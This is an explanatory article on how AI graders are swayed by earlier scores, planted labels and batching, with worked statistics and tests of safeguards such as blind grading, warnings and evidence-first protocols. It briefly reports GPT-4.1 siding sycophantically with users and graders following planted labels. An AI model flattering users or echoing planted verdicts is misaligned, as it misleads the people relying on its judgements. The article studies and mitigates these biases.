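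Suppose earlier scores influence 20% of a school's grades, and the grader never mentions a score that had no effect. If it also never mentions a score that had an effect, as in the Silent Judge study, a grade whose explanation mentions no earlier score still has a 20% chance of having been influenced. If the grader discloses influence 35.5% of the time, the rate found for claims about earlier answers, that chance falls to 14%. At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's disclosure rate of 89.9%, it falls to about 2%.

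If a grader's explanation mentions the scores it has seen, the probability that they influenced its verdict is $pm / (pm + (1-p)f)$, where $p$ is the probability before reading the explanation, $m$ is how often the grader mentions scores when they influence the verdict, and $f$ is how often it mentions them when they don't. If $m$ is 76% and $f$ is 46%, a mention raises the probability only from 20% to 29%. A statement that the grader changed its verdict because of the score is much stronger evidence than a passing reference, so the two should be counted separately.

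The school can't get $m$ and $f$ from the explanations, so it has to run blind and exposed tests first. It could then use explanations to monitor later grades with little effort, but only for similar work and while the model and prompt stay the same.

An explanation that mentions an earlier mark can show that the grader saw it, even if it doesn't prove that the mark influenced the grade. If the explanation correctly refers to "the first marker's 2", the grader has almost certainly seen that mark. The school can search its stored explanations and any available reasoning for such references, then remove the mark and grade those essays again. If the search finds nothing, the school still has to inspect the requests the system sent.

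## Is it always a mistake to take an earlier score into account?

A competent marker's score is evidence about an essay, so a careful person who wanted the most accurate single grade would use it. Whether using it is a mistake depends on what the new grade is for and how much weight the earlier score deserves.

### How much weight an earlier score deserves

Suppose an AI grader's own reading of an essay comes to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and an earlier marker gave the essay 2.0. A score's error variance is the average squared distance between the score and the one the essay deserves, so reliable markers have small variances. Let the variance be 0.25 for the grader's reading and 0.5 for the earlier score. If neither marker is consistently harsh or generous and their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average weights each score by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

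$$\frac{4.4/0.25 + 2.0/0.5}{1/0.25 + 1/0.5} = \frac{17.6 + 4.0}{4 + 2} = 3.6$$

The earlier score gets a third of the weight. The combined grade has an error variance of about 0.17, so it is more accurate than the grader's own reading. If the pass mark is 4, including the earlier score changes the result from a pass to a fail, and on these assumptions the fail is better supported.

The weight falls if the earlier score carries less new information about the essay.

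| What the earlier 2.0 is | Proper weight | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|
| A separate mark for the same essay | 33% | 3.60 |
| A mark whose errors correlate with the grader's at 0.5 | 18% | 3.96 |
| A mark for a draft that the writer has since revised | 14% | 4.06 |
| A random number | 0% | 4.40 |

The third row assumes that revisions make an essay worse as often as better, and that the change in quality has a variance of 1.0. The old score then has a variance of 1.5 instead of 0.5 as a measure of the new version. If revisions usually improve an essay by a point, the grader should treat the 2.0 as a 3.0, which raises the combined grade to 4.2. A random number is as likely to appear beside a good essay as a bad one, so the grader should give it no weight.

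A careful marker would also notice how far apart the two marks are. With these variances and normally distributed errors, two marks for the same essay should differ by 2.4 points or more only about once in 180 essays. With a gap that large, the earlier score may well belong to another draft, another pupil or a different scale, so it makes sense to check that before averaging the two marks.

### Scores that developers show on purpose

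Some developers deliberately put a score in the prompt to help the grader use the scale consistently. *RewardBench 2* gives a grader four responses to each question, and the grader succeeds only if it scores the best above the other three. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham added to the prompt a different question, a response to it, and the score GPT-5.4 had given that response.

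With one call per response, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good response as the example, 73.8% with a bad one and 72.8% with one of each. These gains are no larger than the margin of error, which is about two points on each figure. An example from a different category of question did as well as a good response from the same category, which suggests that any benefit came from seeing the scale in use.

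When the researchers averaged eight calls per response, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and between 81.0% and 81.7% with one. Averaging had apparently already removed the noise that the example was supposed to reduce.

This test could easily miss the main benefit of a scored example, which is a steadier scale. All four responses to a question came with the same example, so if the example raised or lowered all four scores equally, the winner would stay the same. A steadier scale matters more when someone compares scores across questions, and *RewardBench 2* doesn't measure that.

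Kapetanovic and colleagues mention that earlier scores can help human raters, but the study they cite tested language models. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings that 301 young smokers had given to messages about quitting. Five models predicted three of each person's ratings on a five-point scale. When the prompt included the person's profile and seven of their other ratings, accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary prompts, and the best models got 45% to 49% of ratings exactly right. The models were supposed to depend on each person's earlier ratings because the aim was to predict that person's opinions.

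Better evidence about people comes from Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. Da and Huang (2020) found that users who looked at more public information, such as other people's forecasts, gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average forecast became less accurate because it included less of each user's private knowledge.

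According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the group forecast of Estimize users beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64% of the time when they couldn't. Estimize began hiding the estimates in November 2015.

### When the purpose is a second opinion

In the essay example, exposure can improve each grade and still make the result worse. Suppose the school averages the two marks. Separate marks of 4.4 and 2.0 average 3.2, with an error variance of about 0.19. If the grader has already moved to 3.6 because of the earlier score, the average is 2.8 and the variance rises to 0.25. The first marker's opinion now counts twice and makes up two-thirds of the result, although the first marker was less reliable.

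Seeing the earlier score also hides disagreement. The gap between the marks shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.6, and a grader that always gives the earlier score a third of the weight will shrink every gap by a third. If the school sends essays to a third marker when the first two marks differ by at least two points, it will no longer send this one. The school would also overestimate how much its markers agree.

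Exam boards have had the same problem with human markers. Vidal Rodeiro, in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, had examiners re-mark English and Classical Greek scripts, and the new marks agreed more with the original marks when the examiners could see the originals. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that the first marker's notes may have helped the second examiner find the right mark, or that the first marks may simply have swayed the second examiner. Either would increase agreement, so agreement alone doesn't show which one happened.

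Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, came closer to separating them. Fearnley measured how much closer the average of two marks was to a senior examiner's mark than a single mark was. When the examiners worked from clean copies, a second mark brought a small gain in both English and business studies. When the second examiner could see the first one's marks and comments, the gain was half as large in English and zero in business studies. Different examiners marked the clean and annotated scripts, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

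Separate marks can add a lot when markers often disagree. In a 1964 experiment described in *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), four biology teachers' marks had an average correlation of 0.64, while averages of two teachers' marks correlated at 0.84. Some of the pairs may have shared a teacher, which would make the second figure too high.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women in England. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and other readers settle any disagreement. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see the first decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not want to recall her, hiding the decision made no difference.

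Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader worked blind, compared with 20.6% when the second reader did not. The number of cancers found per woman screened was about the same either way. But the screening centres did not assign blinding at random. First readers, who could not have seen a second opinion, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blind, so differences between centres may explain part of the result.

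### What a panel loses

Organisations sometimes use several AI graders, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. If five graders' errors correlate at 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the panel provides as much information as $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation cannot raise this figure above 2.

A shared earlier score can create such a correlation. Suppose five graders with unrelated errors all see the same earlier score and each gives it the proper weight of one-third. With the variances from the essay example, each grader's error variance falls from 0.25 to 0.17. But all five grades contain a third of the first marker's error, so their errors have a correlation of 0.33, and the variance of their average rises from 0.05 to 0.08. If the school instead keeps the earlier score from the graders and adds it once at the end,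 with its proper weight, the variance is about 0.045.

AI graders often make the same mistakes even without seeing a shared score. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

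The mistakes of more accurate models aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The models come from different companies, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders.

These figures measure how much information is duplicated, and they are a poor guide to a panel's accuracy. On the same 400 pairs, a panel of five small open models, each with two prompts, was equivalent to 3.75 independent graders, but its majority vote was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three leading models. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to only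 about 2.6 votes but still beat every one of its members. But Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, apart from a difference of 0.2 percentage points on one set of sentences.

### Do AI graders weigh earlier scores sensibly?

If a grader treats an earlier score as evidence and gives it a weight of one-third, each extra point in that score should raise the new grade by a third of a point. If the earlier score is lower than the blind grade, the grade should fall by the weight multiplied by the difference.

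Kapetanovic and colleagues published enough figures to check this for GPT-4.1 on one summarising task. The four earlier scores they used averaged 2.475. The table uses the change in grade per point of earlier score as the weight and shows the drop that this weight would produce.

| Prompt | Blind grade | Change per point of earlier score | Drop expected from weighting | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
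| Standard | 4.25 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Warning to disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | −0.01 | about 0 | 0.46 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1's grades were about what a sensible grader would give if it thought the earlier score had just under three times the error variance of its own reading. That doesn't show that the model made this calculation, and a weight of 0.27 may be too high for a score given to an earlier draft.

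Weighting the earlier score as evidence doesn't explain why the grade still changed with the warning, because a weight of about zero should have left it unchanged. Treating any failing score as a sign of a weak draft would also be a way of using evidence, but the prompt had told GPT-4.1 to ignore the record.

The first digit of a grade is too coarse a measure to show whether GPT-4.1 gave weight to the earlier score on the creative-writing task, even though its response looked flat. The full record lowered the average grade by 0.44 points more than the revision notice alone did, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.19 on the earlier score. At that weight, the four earlier scores would produce grades from about 4.1 to 4.6, which all begin with a 4. The average grade for each earlier score would show whether the grades really stayed flat.

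Even if a grader clearly responded to a random score, that would not prove it was irrational, because the prompts presented the scores as genuine. Ignoring the scores entirely was right only for someone who knew they were random. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore claim that the grades depended on the earlier scores, not that the models knowingly followed random numbers.

An experimenter could test whether a grader weighs evidence sensibly by keeping the earlier score the same and changing what the prompt says about its source. The prompt could describe a score of 2.0 as a random number, a trainee's mark, or the agreed mark of three senior examiners. A sensible grader would ignore the random number and move furthest towards the examiners' mark. If its grade fell equally far in all three cases, the grader would be reacting to the number without considering its source.

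## Which safeguards work?

The surest safeguard is to keep the earlier score out of the request to the grader. Other safeguards leave the score visible and try to limit its influence, for example by warning the grader or making it write down its evidence first. These have mixed results, and some make the problem worse.

### Taking the score out

A program that assembles grading prompts can give the grader only what it needs, usually the question, the work, the criteria and any reference answer, and leave out earlier scores, attempt numbers, labels from other stages and notices that the work is a revision. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of banned ones, because a list of banned fields will let through a new field, such as "reward", that someone later adds to the records.

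Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing the record of earlier scores and labels from the prompt, but did not test this as a separate treatment. A separate test was hardly necessary, because a prompt without the record is the same as their blind prompt. Removal can fail if some trace of the earlier judgement remains, such as the file name "essay_fail_v2" or a comment that the work is "much better than last time".

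Ordinary code is a better choice than a language model for removing scores and labels before a grader sees them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a person's loan. The models could use a tool to send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one in the prompts it wrote for its copy, but 33% of those prompts still contained a gendered pronoun. For Qwen the figure was 78%.

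If a developer trained the grader on the marks for these same essays, deleting the marks from the prompt doesn't remove their effect on the model's weights. In that case, only new, private labels give a fair check. The grader can also retrieve a score through web search or stored notes after the program has removed it from the prompt, so the school should switch both off for grading.

Removal need not waste a competent marker's score, because the school can still combine the two marks after the grader has finished.

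### A separate request for every item

Verdicts on other items can also shift a grade. Grading each item in a fresh request keeps the grader from seeing them, but it costs more, especially when every request has to include the same long document.

Let $S$ be the number of tokens that all requests share, $L$ the number in one item, and $c$ the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. *Judged in Company* (2026), a study of batch grading, gives the input cost of grading one item in its own request as

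$$cS + L$$

This leaves out the model's output and the one-time cost of storing the shared text. A provider can cache whatever is identical at the start of every request, even across fresh conversations, though Temkit assumes that fresh conversations rule out caching. The shared document therefore needs to come before the essay.

The table shows the formula's results for 500-token essays, with cached text at a tenth of the normal price. Costs are given as the equivalent number of full-price tokens.

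| Set-up | Cost per essay, 20,000 shared tokens | Cost per essay, 1,000 shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests, no caching | 20,500 | 1,500 |
| Separate requests, cached | 2,500 | 600 |
| Batches of 20, cached | 600 | 505 |

Separate requests cost about a fifth more than batches when the instructions are short, and about four times as much with a long document, even with caching.

Some researchers think batches save enough money to be worth using. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) describes a test in which eight models labelled 3,962 expert-labelled tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. In batches of up to 100, six of the eight models lost almost no accuracy, and the cost fell by about 84%. Several models labelled topics more accurately in batches, perhaps because seeing many tweets together helped them place the boundaries between categories.

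Even with that result, batching may change many individual verdicts, since new mistakes and new corrections can cancel out. *Judged in Company* warns that accuracy on a labelled sample understates the effect of batching. It recommends also counting how many decisions differ from those made one item at a time, and how many differ between two random ways of dividing the items into batches. These changes are probably acceptable to a researcher who wants the share of tweets on each topic, but less so to a pupil whose essay fails because of the other essays in its batch.

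People who run an open model themselves can also set its attention mask, which controls what earlier text each token can draw on, so that each verdict depends only on the shared instructions and the item being graded. They can then grade all the items in one request without the items influencing one another, provided that each item's label and position numbering don't depend on its place in the batch.

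Putting each criterion in a separate request may also help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient. It correctly accepted more of the criteria that a response met, but also wrongly accepted more of those the response didn't meet. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Earlier verdicts may have influenced later ones, or handling many criteria at once may have been too difficult. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

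A judgement made in a new session is independent of the earlier conversation, but not necessarily better. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model was better at finding errors in a new session, where it saw only the finished work, than when it reviewed the work repeatedly in the session that produced it. The advantage over a single review in the original session is less certain. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and found F1 scores of 28.6% in the new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.26$).

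### Telling the grader to ignore the score

When someone can't control what else goes into the prompt, a warning is easy to add and uses few extra tokens. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which added about 6% to the tokens in each call. They also tried a prompt that required a step-by-step analysis of each criterion, which added about 18%.

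On one summarising task, neither the warning nor the prompt for step-by-step analysis reduced the effect of an earlier failing score. The record of that score lowered the average grade by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The 95% intervals for the standard prompt and the warning overlap, so the warning may have made no difference, but the interval for step-by-step analysis (0.57 to 0.70) lies well above both.

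The warning worked better on the messaging company's data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's verdict was right, with and without a wrong label in the prompt.

| Prompt | Classifier right: blind | Classifier right: wrong label planted | Classifier wrong: blind | Classifier wrong: its label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 22.5% |
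| Step-by-step | 68.0% | 62.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% |

On the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, a planted label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points with the standard prompt and did not change it with the warning. The 95% interval for the warning runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so some loss remains possible. Even with the warning, seven correct verdicts switched to the planted label. Since the total number of correct verdicts stayed the same, at least seven wrong verdicts must have become right.

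The warning worked less well on messages the classifier had mislabelled. Showing the classifier's label reduced corrections by 10.4 points with the standard prompt and by 7.2 points with the warning.

These results may differ because the warning stopped GPT-4.1 from using the content of the record but not from reacting to its presence. On the summarising task, the warning made the size of the earlier score almost irrelevant, yet the grade still fell. On the company's data, most of the harm from planted labels came from their content, because the extra mistakes matched the planted label rather than the other wrong one. A warning that blocks only the content would therefore remove most of the harm on the company's data but little of it on the summarising task. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it.

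The form of the verdict may also matter. A weak influence can shift a score by a few tenths of a point, but a label changes only if the influence is strong enough to move the message into another category. The two experiments also differ widely in what they cover. The first has hundreds of calls about a single summary, so its narrow intervals apply only to that text, while the second has hundreds of different messages from a single company. Both used only GPT-4.1.

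The warning also changed GPT-4.1's blind grades, although a blind prompt contains no record to ignore. On the summary, it raised the blind average from 4.25 to 4.50. With the failing score in the prompt, it raised the average from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark. The warning had made GPT-4.1 more generous overall, but the failing score lowered the average about as much with the warning (0.46 points) as without it (0.43). Comparing only 3.82 with 4.04 would wrongly suggest that the warning had removed half of the drop.

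Testing whether a grader is independent requires a separate blind condition for each prompt. But a company that can't remove the labels may care more about how often the grader is right when it sees them. With a wrong label in every prompt, GPT-4.1 judged 175 of the 441 messages correctly with the standard prompt and 213 with the warning. The warning is therefore worth trying for such a company, although a real record would also contain many correct labels.

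Christian and Mazor's results are a reason not to rely on such instructions. They varied the person's race and gender in 65 decisions about people and compared each answer with the same model's blind answer, the one it gave when the prompt mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance from the blind answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of answering "yes" rather than "no".

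| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions reduced most of the average differences between groups but didn't remove them all, and both models still favoured Black people under each of the first three. The instructions also often changed how likely the models were to answer "yes" overall. Distance is measured in log-odds, which exaggerate changes in answers that were already nearly certain. For example, moving from a 99% to a 99.99% chance of "yes" counts as a distance of 4.6, even though the answer is the same.

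The last row of the table matters most for software that redacts records. The context window contained both the original case and a correctly redacted version, and the researchers told the model to consider only the redacted one. Its answers were further from its blind answers than when it had no instruction. A redacted copy is useful only in a new request that doesn't include the original.

Instructions can also make a model overcorrect. In a separate experiment on disputes between two people, GPT-4.1 tended to side with whichever person was the user. When told not to be sycophantic, it tended to side against the user. A grader told to distrust a low mark might become too generous. These experiments involved race, gender and the user's identity, not earlier scores, so the effects may differ in size for graders that have seen a score.

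### Evidence before the verdict

Another approach controls the order in which the grader works. Tapwal and colleagues call their version Proof-Before-Preference. The grader first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting a passage to support each note. It must not say which summary is better at this stage. It must then leave the notes unchanged and use only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion. The combined scores decide the ranking.

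In the test, the five graders saw false labels, gave their verdicts, and then saw the true labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the standard prompt, but only 5% to 22% with the evidence-first protocol. Asking them to assess the same four criteria without locked notes hardly helped, as they still changed 76% to 82%.

Some of the improvement follows from the design, since a new label can do little to change a verdict that has to come from notes the grader can't edit. The high rate with the standard prompt may also be partly due to asking the grader again.

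The evidence-first protocol's stability may come partly from ties, because a grader that nearly always declares a tie will appear very stable. In blind comparisons, the graders declared ties about 82% to 94% of the time with this protocol and never with the standard prompt. Most of the pairs were paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the sensible answer. But the protocol would be much less useful if it also produced ties between summaries of clearly different quality. Ties can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt with four criteria and no locked notes also produced them in 71% to 84% of blind comparisons, and its verdicts were still unstable.

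A test with padding gives the locked-notes protocol some independent support. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, the share of verdicts favouring it rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the standard prompt, by 9 to 14 with the four criteria alone, and by at most 2 with locked notes. Padding is part of the work, so nobody can delete it from the prompt as they could a score. The protocol may therefore be most valuable against influences that can't be removed from the prompt.

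The evidence is still thin, because all five graders were small open models and the paper reports no confidence intervals or measurements of cost or speed. The prompt for writing the notes also shows the labels beside the summaries. A grader that sees "LLM" next to a summary could choose flattering quotations for it, and the lock would then preserve the bias. The published template asks for the notes, scores and verdict together, and when it is used that way, the lock is only an instruction to the grader.

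Splitting the grading into two requests would address both weaknesses, though no experiment described here has tried it. The first request would give the grader the work without any labels and ask for notes. Software would store the notes, and the second request would give the grader only those notes and the criteria. The grader would never see a label and could not edit its notes once they were stored. This requires an extra call, and the scores would depend entirely on how well the notes describe the work.

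### Several estimates and mixed batches

Averaging many grades removes random variation, but it doesn't remove an influence that affects all of them. If an earlier score lowers every grade by about 0.4 points, the average of a hundred such grades will also be about 0.4 points too low. Taking a majority vote across batches doesn't remove the effect of batching either. In *Judged in Company*, the majority verdict from fifteen independent batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. When the threshold was adjusted so that batches flagged as many items as single-item grading did, the disagreement fell by at most about half.

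A cheaper idea is to ask for several estimates in one reply. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried this with factual questions. Each prompt included a number that was 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5, and described it as the output of a random number generator. The model gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. The pull of the number is

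$$A = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high number}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low number})}{\ln(\text{high number}) - \ln(\text{low number})}$$

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. Asking for five estimates reduced the average index from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. That increase means the gap between gpt-oss-120b's estimates after the high and low numbers grew from about 3% to about 17%.

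The method therefore helped the model that had followed the number closely and harmed one that had almost ignored it. The model gives all five estimates in one reply, so later estimates can depend on earlier ones, and all five share a context window with the number. Jhang presents these figures as descriptive, not as a confirmed effect, and the models were estimating facts rather than grading. The figures are still enough to rule out recommending the method for every grader.

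Temkit recommends that people who have to grade in batches mix likely passes with likely fails. In the small test described earlier, however, verdicts from mixed batches still differed from those given in fresh conversations. Mixing also requires a guess about which items will pass. If that guess comes from earlier scores, those scores influence the order in which the grader sees the work. A random order avoids this problem.

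With a small budget, it is probably better to follow Temkit's advice and use separate requests for the items the grader is least sure about, since conversation history affected those items about twice as much. A grader's uncertainty can be measured by the probabilities it assigns to each verdict or by how often its verdict changes over repeated blind runs. Running every item several times would cancel the saving, so this approach works best when the interface returns probabilities.

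### Blind marking, then disclosure

Exam boards use blind double marking to get two separate opinions. Two examiners mark the same script, and neither sees the other's marks or comments. In one of the exam studies described earlier, a second mark improved accuracy less when the second examiner could see the first one's work. This method requires a second full marking and a clean copy of every script.

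Forensic science has a related method for cases in which an expert eventually needs information that could bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded. A handwriting expert studies the questioned document and forms an opinion of it before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Information that is objective, relevant and unlikely to bias the expert comes first. *Biased and Biasing* connects the FBI's greater use of a linear approach to its earlier mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield, in which circular reasoning played a part.

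There is good evidence of the problem this method addresses. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

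Changing the order in which people see information may not solve the problem. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. Some reached a conclusion from the autopsy, then changed it to fit background information they received later. The order made little difference to participants' final decisions. The autopsy may provide little evidence of whether such a wound was suicide or homicide, so relying on the background could have been reasonable. But the first opinion still has to be recorded, because the final decision alone would not reveal the change.

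A school could adapt these practices for an AI grader. It would first send each essay in its own request, without any earlier score, and store the grade, the reasons and the exact text of the request. In a new request, it would then give the grader the essay, the blind grade and the first marker's score, and ask whether the grade should change. The grader would have to justify any change by citing something in the essay. The school would log both grades and the reason given.

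Suppose the log shows that the AI grader gave an essay 4.4 blind, then lowered the grade to 3.9 after seeing the first marker's 2.0. The school should use the 4.4 to measure agreement between the markers and to decide whether the essay needs a third marker. It can use the 3.9 as the final mark if it has reason to think that revisions improve accuracy. It should not average the 3.9 with the 2.0, because the first marker's opinion would then count twice.

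No experiment described here has tested this whole procedure on AI graders. In the closest test, Christian and Mazor showed models the answer that a blind copy had given. The models mostly followed it, and their answers were closer to the blind answers than with any of the instructions. But in the disputes between two people, GPT-4.1 followed the blind answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A grader that makes the final decision after disclosure can therefore still be influenced by the disclosed information, which is another reason to keep the blind grade as the official second opinion.

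If a grader sees an earlier score too soon, the mistake is also easier to repair with an AI than with a human examiner, who can't go back to marking blind. A school that finds an earlier score in its prompts can remove it and grade the essays again in fresh requests, as long as the same version of the model is still available.

The log needs a control, because models sometimes change a grade just because they are asked again. For a random sample of essays, the second request should include the blind grade but no earlier score. If 15% of grades change after disclosure and 6% change without it, the earlier scores probably account for about 9 percentage points. The school could also show the grader random scores for another sample, in a test that doesn't affect pupils' marks. If the grader follows the random scores as readily as the real ones, it isn't checking them against the essay, and the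 school should use only the blind grade.

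## Do human memory concepts apply to a model that keeps no memory?

Researchers who study graders that have seen earlier scores take most of their terms from experiments on people, including anchoring, suggestion, source confusion, hindsight and forgetting. Most of these terms describe what happens to a memory between an event and a later judgement. A plain model call has no such interval, because the earlier score is either in the context window, where the model can read it, or absent. Researchers can still use the terms to guess which cues will change a grade, but the explanation for the effect in people often doesn't apply to the model.

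### Anchoring needs no memory

Anchoring is the easiest concept to transfer. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, people gave their estimates moments after seeing a number, so forgetting played no part. Anchoring can occur even when the number is obviously irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals tossed two dice and then gave sentences that moved towards the total.

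Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring, and both describe steps in a person's thinking. In the first, as Yang summarises it, people start from a number they have seen and stop adjusting before they reach an independent estimate. In the second, selective accessibility, considering whether the number could be right brings to mind facts consistent with it.

A model can respond to an irrelevant number without writing out any reasoning steps. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev, a commercial model that answers this way, on a shoplifting case preceded by a line giving the total of two dice. The case stayed the same, but changing the total changed the average sentence Jev gave.

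Psychologists often measure anchoring with an index like Jhang's but without the logarithms, and 0 again means no effect. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that people usually score about 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the eleven models they tested scored in that range or just above it. However, the researchers ignored minus signs, so a shift away from the number also counted as anchoring.

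A model and a person can also have similar averages but very different patterns. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Averaged over both kinds of question, it would look about as anchored as a person, but it didn't behave like a person on either kind. The number it was shown was the only information it had about an invented quantity, so the researchers accept that following it may have been reasonable.

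Grading lies between these extremes. A model's weights contain no settled grade for a new essay, but the essay gives the model evidence for one. Questions on which the model had partial knowledge would be the closest match to grading, but the researchers did not test them.

A useful test also has to distinguish plausible numbers from irrelevant ones, because a single anchoring score for both would mix good use of evidence with error. Jhang notes that AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, makes this distinction. Jhang's own experiment presented identical numbers as either random or from a reliable source. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already answered so many of the trial questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned formal tests of anchoring for those models. General-knowledge questions may therefore reveal little about how current models grade.

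### Suggestion and source confusion

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, 16 of the 50 students who heard "smashed into" said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who heard "hit". The film showed no broken glass. Psychologists call such errors the misinformation effect.

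Psychologists disagreed about what had happened to the original memory. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that later information need not damage it. In their experiments, people who saw a hammer and then read about a screwdriver chose the hammer over a wrench about as often as people who had read nothing misleading.

This dispute doesn't arise for a grader, because the essay is still in the prompt, word for word. If a note wrongly says that the essay has no conclusion, the grader can still read the conclusion. If it repeats the mistake anyway, the fault lies in how it used the text. To check that the text is still accessible, an experimenter can ask the exposed grader to quote the conclusion. The grader that failed the work because of a false expert note had the right evidence throughout, and had already confirmed that all 200 database rows had arrived.

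However, a model may not use all the text in its prompt equally. Temkit cites research showing that models make less use of the middle of long inputs. This can look like forgetting, but moving a passage from the middle to the start may be enough to fix it.

Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from. In a 1993 review, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people infer a memory's source from clues such as how vivid it is, because the memory doesn't include a record of its source. People can therefore mistake something they read or imagined for something they saw.

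A prompt can give the source next to the score, as in "First marker: 2". The grader may still misread an unclear layout, or treat another system's verdict as its own if a developer has placed it under the model's name. A person might remember never having given that verdict, but a model called without added memory has no separate record to check it against.

The parallel with human memory is closer for what a model learned in training, since weights don't keep a reliable record of which document a fact came from. "Have you seen this score before?" can therefore refer to the current prompt, an earlier call, or training. The grader can check the current prompt, but in a plain call it has no access to earlier ones. It may be able to reproduce a score from training, but it has no reliable record of having seen it there. If the grader answers "no", that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen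 the score outside the prompt.

### Hindsight and the blind run

In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had first read that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

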